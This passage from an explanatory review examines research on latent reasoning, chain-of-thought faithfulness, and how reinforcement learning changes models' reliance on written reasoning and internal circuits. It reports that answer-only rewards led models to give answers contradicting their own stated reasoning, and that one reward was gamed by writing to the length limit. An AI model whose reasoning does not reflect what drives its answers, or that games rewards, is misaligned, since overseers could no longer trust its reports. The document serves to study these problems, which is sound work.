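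Training first taught the model to put the markers around stretches of reasoning where the original model had been uncertain what to write next, then gradually replaced the words inside them with latent steps. The final stage, RL with GRPO, rewarded correct answers and properly paired markers, with an extra reward for a correct answer that used a latent block. This encouraged the model to open latent blocks but didn't specify what the latent steps should contain. As in the main chess run, gradients passed only through the written text. Yang and colleagues say the earlier training was therefore the main influence on the latent steps.

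Most of the measurements taken both before and after reinforcement learning concerned the decision to enter latent mode. The share of problems on which the model opened a latent block fell from 81% to 58%. At points where training had placed an opening marker, the model's probability of writing one fell from 0.85 to 0.48. One token later, the probability remained close to zero, so the model still opened blocks at specific points.

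The effect on accuracy is less clear. Yang and colleagues report results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In their strongest run, accuracy on problems with a latent block rose from 66.7% before RL to 79.3% after it. In the run they used for the interventions, accuracy on such problems rose from 66.7% to 67.8% at the main checkpoint after RL.

They report interventions only for the model after RL. They replaced every latent input with either zeros or noise of the same length, or skipped the latent block so that the model continued as if it had never written the opening marker. On problems that the undisturbed model had solved using a latent block, accuracy fell from 100% (by definition) to 33.3% with zeros, 90.5% with noise and 81.0% with the block skipped.

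Yang and colleagues conclude that the latent step performs important computation specific to the problem, but the small loss from noise is better evidence that most vectors of ordinary length would work. They argue that zeros destroy this computation, while noise of the same length preserves the "local geometry" of the hidden state. But a random vector is almost perpendicular to the one it replaces, so it loses nearly everything encoded in the direction. If the answer depended on the particular hidden state, noise should do nearly as much harm as zeros.

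Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for evidence about content. On a trigonometry problem, words such as "inverse", "arc" and "angle" were among the top candidates at the first latent step. This suggests that the hidden state contains information about the problem, which may not be true of the chess thoughts. It doesn't show that the later text depends on that information, and they warn against treating the words as a faithful record of the reasoning.

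### The effect of choosing solved problems

Yang and colleagues don't state how many solved problems they tested. The smallest number that fits all three percentages is 21, with 7 still answered correctly under zeros, 19 under noise and 17 after skipping. If they tested 21, the difference between noise and skipping is two problems. The 95% confidence interval would be about 1% to 30% for the loss from noise and about 5% to 42% for the loss from skipping. A larger multiple of 21 would also fit the percentages and would narrow these intervals.

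Testing only problems that the model had already solved also makes any disturbance look harmful. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems, and a slight disturbance turns 8 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. The model still solves 70. But a researcher who looked only at the original 70 would find 62 still right, an apparent loss of 11.4 percentage points, and would miss the 8 new successes among the other 30.

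Something like this may have happened with Switch. Over all the problems tested, solved or not, it scored 72% with noise, 70% after skipping and 42% with zeros. The same checkpoint scored 72.6% on MATH-500 when undisturbed. If the intervention problems were typical of the whole set, noise barely lowered the overall score and skipping lowered it by two or three points.

The chess results can be scored the same way as the Switch subset. In the test on 1,000 boards, the undisturbed model played 567 legal moves. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when only its original successes are counted.

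| Intervention after RL | Switch, loss on solved problems | Chess, loss on boards with a legal move |
|---|---|---|
| Matched noise | 9.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Removing or skipping the latent steps | 19.0 points | 7.8 points |
| Zeros | 66.7 points | 80.4 points |

Kshirsagar treats the gap between Switch's 9.5-point loss from noise and the chess model's unchanged score as an unresolved disagreement, and lists the choice of solved problems as one possible cause. When both models are scored the same way, they differ by only 3.7 points under noise, well within the uncertainty for 21 problems. They differ more when the latent steps are removed. This might mean that Switch gets more from those steps, but it could also be because skipping them removes the markers too and changes how the model continues.

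There is no breakdown of the wrong answers that Switch gave with zeros. If most were garbled or missing, as in chess, its large loss would be weak evidence about mathematical reasoning. The evidence that Switch uses the latent step would be stronger if the answers were well-formed solutions that went wrong where that step should have helped.

Kshirsagar's reading better fits both sets of results on whether the models need the particular direction of their latent vectors, since neither model needs it much. But neither study shows whether the model uses that direction when the vector is intact.

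### The swap that could decide between them

An interchange intervention on Switch could test this directly. For example, one problem might ask for the cost of 3 tickets at $7 each after a $5 discount, and another might ask the same question about 4 tickets, so the answers are $16 and $23. A researcher would look for pairs like this in which Switch opens a latent block at the multiplication and doesn't write the product beforehand. She would then run the 3-ticket problem with the latent inputs from the 4-ticket problem.

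If the latent block supplies the product, the model should continue from 28 and answer $23. If the block is only a placeholder, the model should use the prompt instead, continuing from 21 to $16. Noise trials would show how often the model answers $23 by accident. The researcher should also record the first number the model writes after the block, because it may start from 28 and then switch to the 3 tickets given in the prompt.

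Running the swap before and after RL would show whether reliance had changed. If the donor-following rate stayed the same while the loss from noise shrank, RL would have coincided with greater robustness and no drop in reliance. If the rate fell as well, the model would have come to rely less on its latent steps. Other researchers can already run the post-RL test, because the model page for LARK-Lab's *SWITCH* provides those weights and points to the analysis code and training data. The pre-RL test needs the earlier checkpoint or a new model trained in the same way.

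The same swap would be less useful on the chess model, because thoughts from different boards are nearly identical. A researcher would have to isolate the small part that varies and magnify it, which could create an off-distribution input. The chess model is also a poor choice for testing whether RL makes models stop using their thoughts, since the tests found no sign that it used the thoughts' content before RL. A GPT-2 Coconut model trained on arithmetic would be a better starting point, because the tests described earlier suggest that it does use its thoughts, and RL could reduce that reliance.

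## Does reinforcement learning make models depend less on their written reasoning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and its answer when the reward depends only on the answer. The clearest evidence comes from models trained on chess with the same RL algorithm but two different rewards, which reached about the same accuracy. When researchers edited the evaluations in the written reasoning, models trained with one reward changed their move more than twice as often as models trained with the other. However, models that reason at length recover well from damaged text, often because they read the damaged text and correct the errors.

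### What an unchanged answer can mean

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic described several edits to a model's written reasoning that researchers still use. Truncation cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer immediately. Another edit inserts a mistake into one step and lets the model continue from there. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the meaning, to test whether the wording affects the answer.

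If inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning doesn't change its answer, the model may still have needed that reasoning. It may have read the mistake and corrected it, as in the earlier example of an inserted wrong sum.

When the reasoning is truncated, the model can't go on to correct it, but an unchanged answer is still ambiguous. The model may never have needed the reasoning, or it may have already done the useful part before the cut.

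### Interrupting a model's own reasoning

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine had already solved. They kept the first 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each model's own correct reasoning, made one of seven changes, and had the same model continue, which gave it plenty of room to recover.

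Each model continued every edited text eight times. The main score, majority robustness, is the share of problems on which at least five of the eight answers were right. Most models scored close to 100% on most edits in all three subjects. The two strongest, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, stayed above 99% even after five successive wrong steps with room to reason between the steps.

Larger models generally recovered better. In one comparison at the 30% point, a 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on 65.3% of problems, an 8-billion-parameter model on 94.0% and QwQ-32B on 99.3%. Von Recum and colleagues also had models continue each other's edited reasoning, and found that recovery depended far more on which model finished the reasoning than on which model started it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when continuing the smallest model's text. The smallest model recovered on 67.1% when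 continuing QwQ-32B's text, barely more than when continuing its own.

Early edits did more harm than late ones. An edit at the 90% point leaves nearly all of the correct reasoning in place, so recovery there is weak evidence about whether the model needed the altered step. The question also stays in the prompt, and the model can use it to redo whatever the edit removed.

Recovery usually made the reasoning longer. The table gives the change in length relative to the original reasoning, not counting the inserted text. The averages and medians come from the nine models' individual figures.

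| Change to the reasoning | Average change in length | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Add a correct step written by another model | +50% | +6% |
| Paraphrase everything so far | +28% | −37% |
| Insert random characters into the last step | +86% | +18% |
| Replace the last step with Wikipedia text | +229% | +158% |
| Add a wrong step | +58% | +16% |
| Insert a false mathematical fact | +64% | +20% |
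| Replace the last step with reasoning on another topic | +96% | +35% |

Only the Wikipedia text made the median model write more than twice as much, and average growth exceeded 200% only with that text. Much of that average comes from two models, the smallest (+665%) and Phi-4-reasoning-plus (+625%). The other seven averaged +110%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also wrote about five times as much after a *correct* added step, so most of its extra text was probably not a response to errors.

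### Why costly recovery shows that the model read the text

One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is put in front of it. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a passage about the US government's power to end slavery, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote that the passage was about slavery and the Civil War, then returned to the problem. The model must have processed the passage to identify its subject.

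The lengths provide more systematic evidence. The same outside model wrote the correct and the wrong steps, and the researchers inserted both at the same points. If the content of the steps had made no difference, both kinds should have added about the same amount of text. The wrong steps added more in eight of the nine models, all except Phi-4-reasoning-plus. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, wrong steps added 20.0% and correct steps 4.6%. In QwQ-32B, wrong steps added 16.4% and correct steps 8.0%.

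So the content of a step affects what most of these models write next. This doesn't establish whether it affects the final answer, because the models usually caught the mistake. A model that checks its reasoning may still depend on every step in which it finds no error. The robustness score can't measure that dependence, because it counts right answers without tracking whether wrong ones followed from the inserted mistake.

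#### Doubt and paraphrase

Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait". Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to classify the 20 sentences after each edit. In undisturbed reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after random text or an error and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in runs that reached the right answer, but this could just mean that better runs contain more checking.

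Adding the doubt deliberately is a better test. On the logic problems, the researchers appended "Wait" right after each edit. This raised majority robustness by 20.5 percentage points for unrelated reasoning inserted at the 10% point, but by only 0.9 points for wrong steps, perhaps because the models already recovered from nearly all of them. Doubt seems to help most when a model has started to follow an irrelevant line of thought.

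Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed hedges and self-corrections, leaving doubt in only 6.8% of the reworded sentences, and the models then expressed doubt in only 7.6% of the sentences they wrote next. Reasoning became 22% to 62% shorter in seven of the nine models. In mathematics, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including false facts and random characters.

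Style can explain why paraphrasing the written reasoning changed the answer. The models imitated the style of the text they were continuing, and a confident style contains fewer checks. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the original wording carried hidden information. The written reasoning did influence the answer, but through its style rather than its content, so sensitivity to paraphrase shouldn't count as reliance on content.

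### Did RL teach models to backtrack?

The results from the nine models don't establish whether RL caused this ability, because several of the models are distilled versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Distillation is a form of SFT in which a model learns by imitating another model. Von Recum and colleagues count a model as a reasoning model if it went through RL itself or was distilled from a model that did.

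The same problem affects a comparison by Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They gave two models 25 mathematics and logic questions and damaged the output during generation by inserting "not", inserting "\*MEOW\*", or deleting five characters every 100 tokens.

| Damage every 100 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
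| None | 40% | 56% |
| Insert "not" | 28% | 56% |
| Insert "\*MEOW\*" | 28% | 44% |
| Delete five characters | 24% | 48% |

The reasoning model kept a larger share of its score under all three kinds of damage. But "\*MEOW\*" lowered both models' scores by exactly 12 percentage points, so the reasoning model's higher retention ratio in that case (0.79 against 0.70) comes entirely from its higher starting score. The reported standard errors of about four points imply that the models answered each question several times. With only 25 different questions, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

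The reasoning model was trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi describe it as a distilled version of the same Qwen model, but DeepSeek lists a different starting point, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the difference in robustness is real, it suggests that a model can become more robust by imitation, without RL of its own.

A comparison by von Recum and colleagues suggests that the benefit of reasoning training varies by task. They asked two versions of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 to find the first mistake in someone else's reasoning. On word sorting, the reasoning version succeeded 50.8% of the time and the instruct version 2.8%. On multi-step arithmetic, their success rates were nearly equal, at 76.4% and 76.0%. The two versions are separate finished models rather than checkpoints from one training run, so this comparison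 doesn't isolate the effect of RL either.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi argue that backtracking is a general strategy that models learn in training. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro classify the backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's answers to ten questions, and found that the vast majority of it corrected no error. They reason that a model can't reliably detect its own mistakes, so it learns to check often.

DeepSeek-R1 was trained with RL, so this evidence is more relevant, but it comes from very few questions and includes no checkpoint from before RL. The researchers also found backtracking in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no special training for reasoning. RL may therefore make an existing behavior more frequent rather than create a new one, which is how the researchers describe this kind of training.

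### Regenerating a step instead of editing it

Wikipedia passages and inserted meows are unlike anything a model would normally write in its reasoning. Resampling avoids this problem by using the model's own alternatives. A researcher deletes a chosen sentence and everything after it, has the model continue from that point many times, and compares the resulting answers with those from runs that kept the sentence.

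*Thought Branches* (2025) defines the importance of sentence Sᵢ as

importance(Sᵢ) = KL(answers without Sᵢ, answers with Sᵢ)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence defined earlier. "Without Sᵢ" means that the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning in its place. To decide which sentences are different, the method measures their similarity to the original and keeps those below the median.

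*Thought Anchors* (2025) applied resampling to two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty influenced the answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation or recalled a fact. This fits the evidence that doubt helps recovery. But calculations may score low partly because they are easy to redo. For example, if resampling removes the line "500 + N = 9N − 12", the model can derive it again two sentences later.

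*Thought Branches* therefore also measures whether the model restates an idea after it is deleted. An idea's resilience is the number of times a researcher has to remove it before the model stops restating it. A second measure of importance, counterfactual++, compares the model's answers when the idea appears nowhere in the reasoning.

Suppose a model answers 64 in 90% of runs that contain the equation. After one deletion, the equation returns in 75% of the new runs, and 90% of those still answer 64. Among the other 25%, only a fifth do. Overall, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 72.5% of the new runs answer 64. If all the other answers count as one group, the importance is

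0.725 ln(0.725/0.9) + 0.275 ln(0.275/0.1) ≈ 0.12

If the researcher keeps removing the equation until it stays away, and again a fifth of runs answer 64, the importance is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36

The model seldom finds the answer without the equation, but deleting the equation once makes it look nearly irrelevant. The equation scores low on this test because the model writes it back in.

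Comparing resilience and counterfactual++ importance before and after RL could help separate robustness from reliance. If resilience rose while counterfactual++ importance stayed the same, the model would have become better at restoring ideas it still needed. A fall in counterfactual++ importance would mean that the answer depended less on those ideas after RL.

### Right answers that contradict the reasoning

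Some models keep the right answer without correcting an error in their written reasoning. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They began each model's reasoning with a false statement about the picture, for example about which side of an object faces the camera. In some cases the model kept arguing for the false statement but still chose the correct option.

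In the recoveries described above, the correction appears in the text. Here, the answer contradicts the conclusion of the reasoning, so it can't have come from that conclusion. The model may have taken it from the image or from an earlier part of the text. Among five open models trained with RL from the same starting model, those that best withstood the false statements also contradicted their own reasoning most often.

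Zhao, Shah and colleagues also gave these models an empty piece of reasoning and had them answer straight away. Across five models and five tests, accuracy fell in 12 cases, rose in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 2.25 percentage points and the largest rise was 6.15. The models became less certain of their answers in every case reported, so the reasoning had some effect on the probabilities even where removing it didn't lower accuracy.

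To see what RL contributes, the researchers trained the starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, with GRPO and tested it at several points during training. The reward was 0.1 for the right format and 1 if the answer was also correct. Accuracy rose during training, even when the reasoning began with a false statement. But the share of responses with both a correct answer and reasoning consistent with it generally fell, so a growing share of the correct answers were inconsistent with their reasoning.

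This is direct evidence that RL with an answer-only reward can weaken the connection between a model's reasoning and its answer. However, the evidence only concerns whether the two agree, as judged by another language model. A model that chose its answer first and then wrote matching reasoning would score perfectly without relying on that reasoning. The results also varied a lot between repeated training runs, sometimes more than between different sets of training data.

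Training on perturbed examples improved robustness but did not fix the disagreement. In one version, 40% of training questions came with an added caption or opening line of reasoning, either true or false. The model became much better at resisting false captions, but agreement still drifted down. Rewarding agreement directly preserved it, but combining that reward with the perturbed examples tended to make training collapse, with the model simply following the helpful captions and opening lines.

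Agreement between a model's written reasoning and its answer doesn't always fall during RL. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), very small models (20 and 50 million parameters) learned to choose moves in puzzles. During RL, they became more likely to mention the correct move in their reasoning and to choose the best move they had considered. This suggests a closer connection between reasoning and answer, although the study didn't test it by editing the reasoning.

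### Does the reward decide how much the text matters?

The most useful experiment keeps the RL algorithm the same and changes the reward. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first used SFT to teach models a fixed way of reasoning about chess. The model considers several moves, estimates the chance of winning after each, and concludes with the best one. Because this structure is fixed, a program can extract every claim and check it against the rules of chess or the engine Stockfish.

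The models then went through GRPO with one of two rewards. The first rewarded only the format and the quality of the chosen move. The second, called verifiable process supervision, was

R = R_form + R_acc + λ Σ w_k r_k

where R_form and R_acc are the rewards for format and move quality, r_k is the score for one kind of claim in the reasoning, w_k is its weight, and λ sets how much the reasoning counts overall. The weights shift during training towards the claims that the model still gets wrong. One of the scores checks whether the model concludes with the move to which it gave the highest chance of winning.

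| | SFT only | SFT, then answer-only reward | SFT, then process supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found (Qwen3-8B) | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Conclusion matches own win estimates (Qwen3-8B) | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Conclusion matches own win estimates (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |
| Move changes when the stated conclusion is edited | No figure | 57.8% | 83.6% |
| Move changes when the win estimates are edited | No figure | 41.5% | 93.6% |

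With the answer-only reward, accuracy more than doubled while the reasoning became less coherent. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers contradicted its win estimates in nearly 70% of positions. The answers of two smaller Qwen models, with 4 and 1.7 billion parameters, almost never matched their estimates. Process supervision reached the same accuracy and kept agreement between answers and estimates close to 100%.

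The last two rows come from interventions, so they are better evidence about reliance. Kim and colleagues either replaced the move named in the conclusion with another candidate or changed which candidate had the highest estimated chance of winning. The final move changed much more often under process supervision.

The difference probably overstates the gap in reliance somewhat. The answer-only models often gave nearly identical win estimates for every move, or left them out, so editing the estimates may have changed little in the text. The researchers also counted any change of move, even to one the edited text didn't favour. Because they didn't edit the reasoning of the SFT-only models, the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from answer-only RL reducing reliance and how much from process supervision increasing it. The agreement scores suggest that answer-only RL accounts for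 much of the gap, since process supervision barely raised agreement above its SFT level.

Process supervision directly rewards agreement between reasoning and moves, which may explain why the models' moves follow their reasoning. A smaller experiment on the GSM8K arithmetic problems tested rewards that did not check agreement. Agreement between reasoning and answer was 82.1% after SFT and fell to 62.1% with an answer-only reward. It was 81.7% when the reward also checked the arithmetic in each step, so adding this check prevented nearly all of the decline.

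Greater reliance on written reasoning didn't bring greater robustness to a changed prompt. Kim and colleagues write that process supervision lost less accuracy when they altered the instructions, but according to their figures it lost more. When the prompt allowed free-form reasoning, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points with process supervision and by 4.1 with the answer-only reward.

Another approach is to reward the model when its reasoning influences its answer. In *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated how much tiny changes in the reasoning tokens affect the probability of the answer. They did the same for the prompt's effect on the reasoning and on the answer. When they used these raw sensitivities as a reward, the model learned to write until it hit the length limit. They therefore scrambled the word order, measured the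 sensitivity that remained, and subtracted it from the original values as unrelated to meaning.

The final reward combines an accuracy score r with three influence scores:

R = (0.7r^0.2 + 0.1s₁^0.2 + 0.1s₂^0.2 + 0.1s₃^0.2)^5

With an accuracy score of 0.8 and influence scores of 0.5, the reward is about 0.70. If the influence scores rise to 0.9, the reward rises to about 0.83. Wang, Huang and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 5.49% over their baselines on four datasets, and better performance when they made small changes to the facts of a problem.

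But this reward doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning matters more. Each influence score measures how far the sensitivities concentrate in one direction, not how large they are. If the sensitivities have strengths of 4 and 3 in two perpendicular directions, the score is 16/25, or 0.64. Dividing both strengths by 100 leaves the score at 0.64, although the reasoning now has almost no effect. To find out whether the answer had come to depend on the reasoning, researchers would need to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

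The source of the reward may also affect whether models correct themselves in the text. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human rater and gave it pairs of correct answers in which only one contained backtracking. On mathematics problems with standard rating instructions, it chose the answer without backtracking 78% of the time, and 72% of the time when they compared the shortest answer of each kind. RL on such preferences would discourage visible correction, while a reward for correct answers would not penalize it directly.

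The chess comparison is strong evidence that the reward matters more than the use of RL itself, since both groups went through RL from the same starting point. But the task limits the reward's effect. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested answer-only RL on many kinds of puzzle. On some, cutting the reasoning short after training left the answer probabilities essentially unchanged. Models could solve many of the tasks without written reasoning, so RL could improve their accuracy without making the text useful. Where the reasoning was still important after training, it had been important from the start. An answer-only reward therefore seems to preserve reliance on written reasoning mainly in tasks where the model has no easier way to reach the answer.

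## Does reinforcement learning spread computation over more internal components?

Reinforcement learning (RL) appears to spread influence over somewhat more of a model's internal connections, but researchers haven't shown that this makes any one connection less necessary. If RL created redundant paths through the network, they could explain why a model loses less performance when damaged after training. Most of the evidence comes from comparing connections, attention heads, features and weights before and after training, rather than from removing components and measuring how much performance drops.

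### Estimating every connection at once

Every attention or MLP block adds its output to the hidden state that later blocks read, so researchers can treat the network as a graph in which each block connects to every later one. They can measure how much a connection matters by subtracting the earlier block's output from the later block's input and checking how much this raises the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Each connection needs a separate run, and a model with 7 billion parameters has well over a thousand connections.

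Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from one forward run and one backward pass. The forward run records each block's output, O. The backward pass calculates the gradient of the loss at each later block's input, H, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that input changed slightly. The estimate for one connection is

change in loss ≈ −(∇_H L) · O

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If O is (2, 1) and the gradient is (−0.1, 0.05), the estimate is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so removing the connection should raise the loss by about 0.15. To estimate the effect of replacing the output with another one, the researcher uses the old output minus the new one in place of O.

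Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, applied the removal version to four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. The second model had been trained with RL (PPO or GRPO) in three pairs and with direct preference optimization (DPO) in the fourth. DPO takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. It learns from a fixed or rarely updated set of answers, while PPO and GRPO keep scoring new answers that the model generates during training.

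The test problems came from three mathematics datasets, GSM8K, MATH and College Math, and included only problems that both models in a pair had solved. The loss measured how well each model predicted the beginning of its own answer. A connection with a high score therefore influences how the model writes its solution, but it may not influence whether the solution is correct.

The researchers summarised the scores in three ways. Activation intensity is the average absolute score. Entropy is higher when the absolute scores are more varied. Kurtosis is higher when a few extreme scores dominate. For example, kurtosis is about 95 if one connection in a hundred has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, but about 5 if ten in a hundred have a score of 1.

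The table gives the change after training as a range over the three problem sets, using the longest stretch of text with results for each pair.

| Starting model and training | Intensity | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | +2% to +13% | +8% to +136% | −36% to −38% |
| Mistral, PPO | +13% to +20% | +28% to +612% | −13% to −31% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, GRPO | +12% to +24% | +24% to +77% | −23% to −28% |
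| Qwen2.5, DPO | −5% to −1% | −5% to +22% | −10% to −18% |

After RL, intensity and entropy rose and kurtosis fell in all three pairs. Score patterns also varied more from problem to problem. The results were less consistent on shorter stretches of text, and DeepSeek-Math's intensity on College Math fell at three of the four lengths tested.

Influence was still very concentrated after RL. DeepSeek-Math's kurtosis on MATH fell from 303 to 189. In the simplified example above, that would mean going from about one active connection in 310 to about one in 195.

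Zhang, Hao and colleagues attribute the weaker changes under DPO to its fixed answers, which expose the model to fewer ways of solving each problem. But they studied only one DPO pair, and it differed from the RL pairs in both its starting model and its training data. Either difference could explain the weaker changes.

### Do more active connections mean more redundancy?

Zhang, Hao and colleagues conclude that RL makes the flow of information more redundant and more flexible. The scores don't show that the flow becomes more redundant, and in a simple case redundancy makes the scores smaller.

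In the earlier example, two routes each add 3 to the right answer's logit lead. With two possible answers and a lead of d, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−d)). The table compares a model with only one of these routes to a model with both.

| | One route | Two routes |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rise in loss from removing one route | 0.142 | 0.007 |
| Actual rise from removing one route | 0.645 | 0.046 |
| Actual rise from removing both routes | Not applicable | 0.691 |

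The spare route cuts the estimate for the first route by about 95%. Edge attribution patching measures only the effect of small changes, and with both routes running, the model gives its answer such a high probability that a small change barely affects the loss. A rise in intensity could instead mean that blocks are writing larger outputs or that later blocks have become more sensitive to them.

To test for redundancy, a researcher has to remove components separately and together. In the example, removing both routes together does about 7.5 times as much damage as the sum of removing each separately. Gong and colleagues found a ratio of 1.9 when they removed GPT-2's name movers and their backups. If RL made a model more redundant, ratios like these should rise during training. A researcher would also need to check the logits, because the loss flattens as the lead grows. Zhang, Hao and colleagues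 didn't remove any connections, so their results don't show whether RL increases redundancy.

The paper also tries to test whether the internal changes cause better performance. It reports two training runs of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K that differed only in temperature, which controls how random the sampled answers are. At a temperature of 0.6, accuracy reached 51.2%, and intensity and entropy peaked higher. At 1.0, accuracy stalled at around 36.5%. The paper presents this as support for a causal link, but temperature affects everything the model learns. More successful training could have produced both the higher accuracy and the stronger connections.

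### Keeping the same attention heads

Another approach is to compare the circuit for a task before and after training. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* to study why models lose old abilities when they learn a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT and with a variant of GRPO.

To find each circuit, they took chemistry questions and made altered versions with different correct answers, for example by swapping the molecule. They then ran the model on the original question while mixing in what each attention head had computed on the altered one:

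head output = (1 − m) × original output + m × altered output

Each head had its own value of m between 0 and 1. The search adjusted these values to make the model give the altered question's answer while changing as few heads as possible, and gradually pushed each value towards 0 or 1. The heads that ended up swapped form the circuit. Swapping them is an interchange intervention on many heads at once, so it is evidence that the circuit's heads together hold content that affects the answer.

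The circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads before training, about 265 after SFT and about 296 after RL. On this measure, RL left the task spread over about as many heads as in the original model, while SFT reduced the number.

The circuit after RL contained about 68% of the heads in the original circuit, compared with 52% after SFT. These circuits are so large that random sets of the same sizes would contain about 51% and 46% of those heads, so the RL figure is moderately above chance and the SFT figure only slightly above it. Some of the apparent turnover may also come from variation in the circuit search. Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report how closely two searches of the same model would agree.

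It is also unclear whether RL preserved these heads or brought them back. Rojas Nunez and colleagues write that they started RL from the SFT model. If that model had already lost nearly half the original heads from its circuit, RL must have restored some of them. However, in their plot of overlap during training, both methods start at 100%.

#### Why keeping a circuit doesn't settle dependence

Training can make a model depend more or less on the heads in a circuit without changing which heads are in it. Suppose three heads each add 2 to the right answer's lead, for a total of 6. If training changes their contributions to 5, 0.5 and 0.5, the total stays the same, but removing the first head now leaves a lead of 1 instead of 4. If training instead leaves the three heads unchanged and adds a separate route that adds 4, the model can still answer correctly with all three removed.

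Rojas Nunez and colleagues therefore also scored each head's necessity and sufficiency. They measured necessity as the drop in the answer's log-probability when they disrupted only that head, and sufficiency as how much of the behaviour remained when they kept only that head. SFT produced a cluster of heads that scored highly on both. After RL, the scores were spread much as they were in the original model. So SFT seems to have made some heads more critical, but the scores give little sign that RL made single heads less critical than in the original model.

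Another of their measures suggests that the model relied on its circuit more after RL than after SFT. When they swapped the answer key, the heads' measured effect on the output was 10.6 after two rounds of RL and 6.3 after two rounds of SFT. These results come from one small model, and the search covered only attention heads, so it would miss any backup path through the MLPs.

### Features that appear during RL

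Individual heads often do several jobs, so some researchers compare features instead. A feature is a direction in the hidden states that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a step in an argument. A sparse crosscoder is a small network that describes the hidden states of two models with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then rebuilds each model's hidden state from the list, using a separate vector for each feature in each model. Comparing the sizes of those vectors shows whether a feature belongs mainly to one model:

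specificity = size in trained model / (size in base model + size in trained model)

A value of 0.5 means the two models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means it is almost unique to the trained model.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with RL (GRPO). SFT produced many features with specificity above 0.8, but RL produced very few. They found the same contrast in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This suggests that RL mostly adjusts how a model uses features it already has. But the SFT models were trained to imitate reasoning written by a larger model, at a learning rate 50 times higher than the RL models, so the kind of training signal isn't the only possible cause of the difference.

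Shi and colleagues also report that the most specific features kept changing during RL, while those from SFT settled early. This is weaker evidence because they trained a new crosscoder at each checkpoint and, as they note elsewhere, the same feature number can refer to different features in different crosscoders.

#### Do the features affect the answers?

Shi and colleagues looked for features that matter on problems the RL model solved and the base model didn't, using five general question sets. They selected features that were more active in the RL model on these problems in all five sets. This gave 50 features in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in the 7-billion-parameter one. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the problems. Amplifying them in the base models let those models solve 12.5% to 56%.

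As in the Switch tests, the problems chosen were ones the RL model had answered correctly and the base model had not. A disturbance can therefore only lower the RL model's score or raise the base model's, so almost any disturbance will look effective. On a question with four options, switching the base model from its wrong answer to a random other option would give the correct answer a third of the time. Seven of the ten reported gains are no higher than about 36%. Disturbing an equal number of random features would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen ones, but Shi and colleagues report no such control.

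In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, presented at ICML 2026, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics using GRPO and LoRA. When they retrained the crosscoder from different random starting points, the features specific to the RL model reappeared. But in a test with 100 paired cases, removing those features did not do detectably more harm than the control, a random change of the same size.

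They also compared the base model with itself. When both sides of the crosscoder received identical hidden states, no model-specific features appeared in any of 12 runs. When the two sides received different halves of the data, 50 to 200 times as many model-specific features appeared as in the comparison with the RL model, and they were about as stable. A feature can therefore reliably look specific to one model even when the two models are identical.

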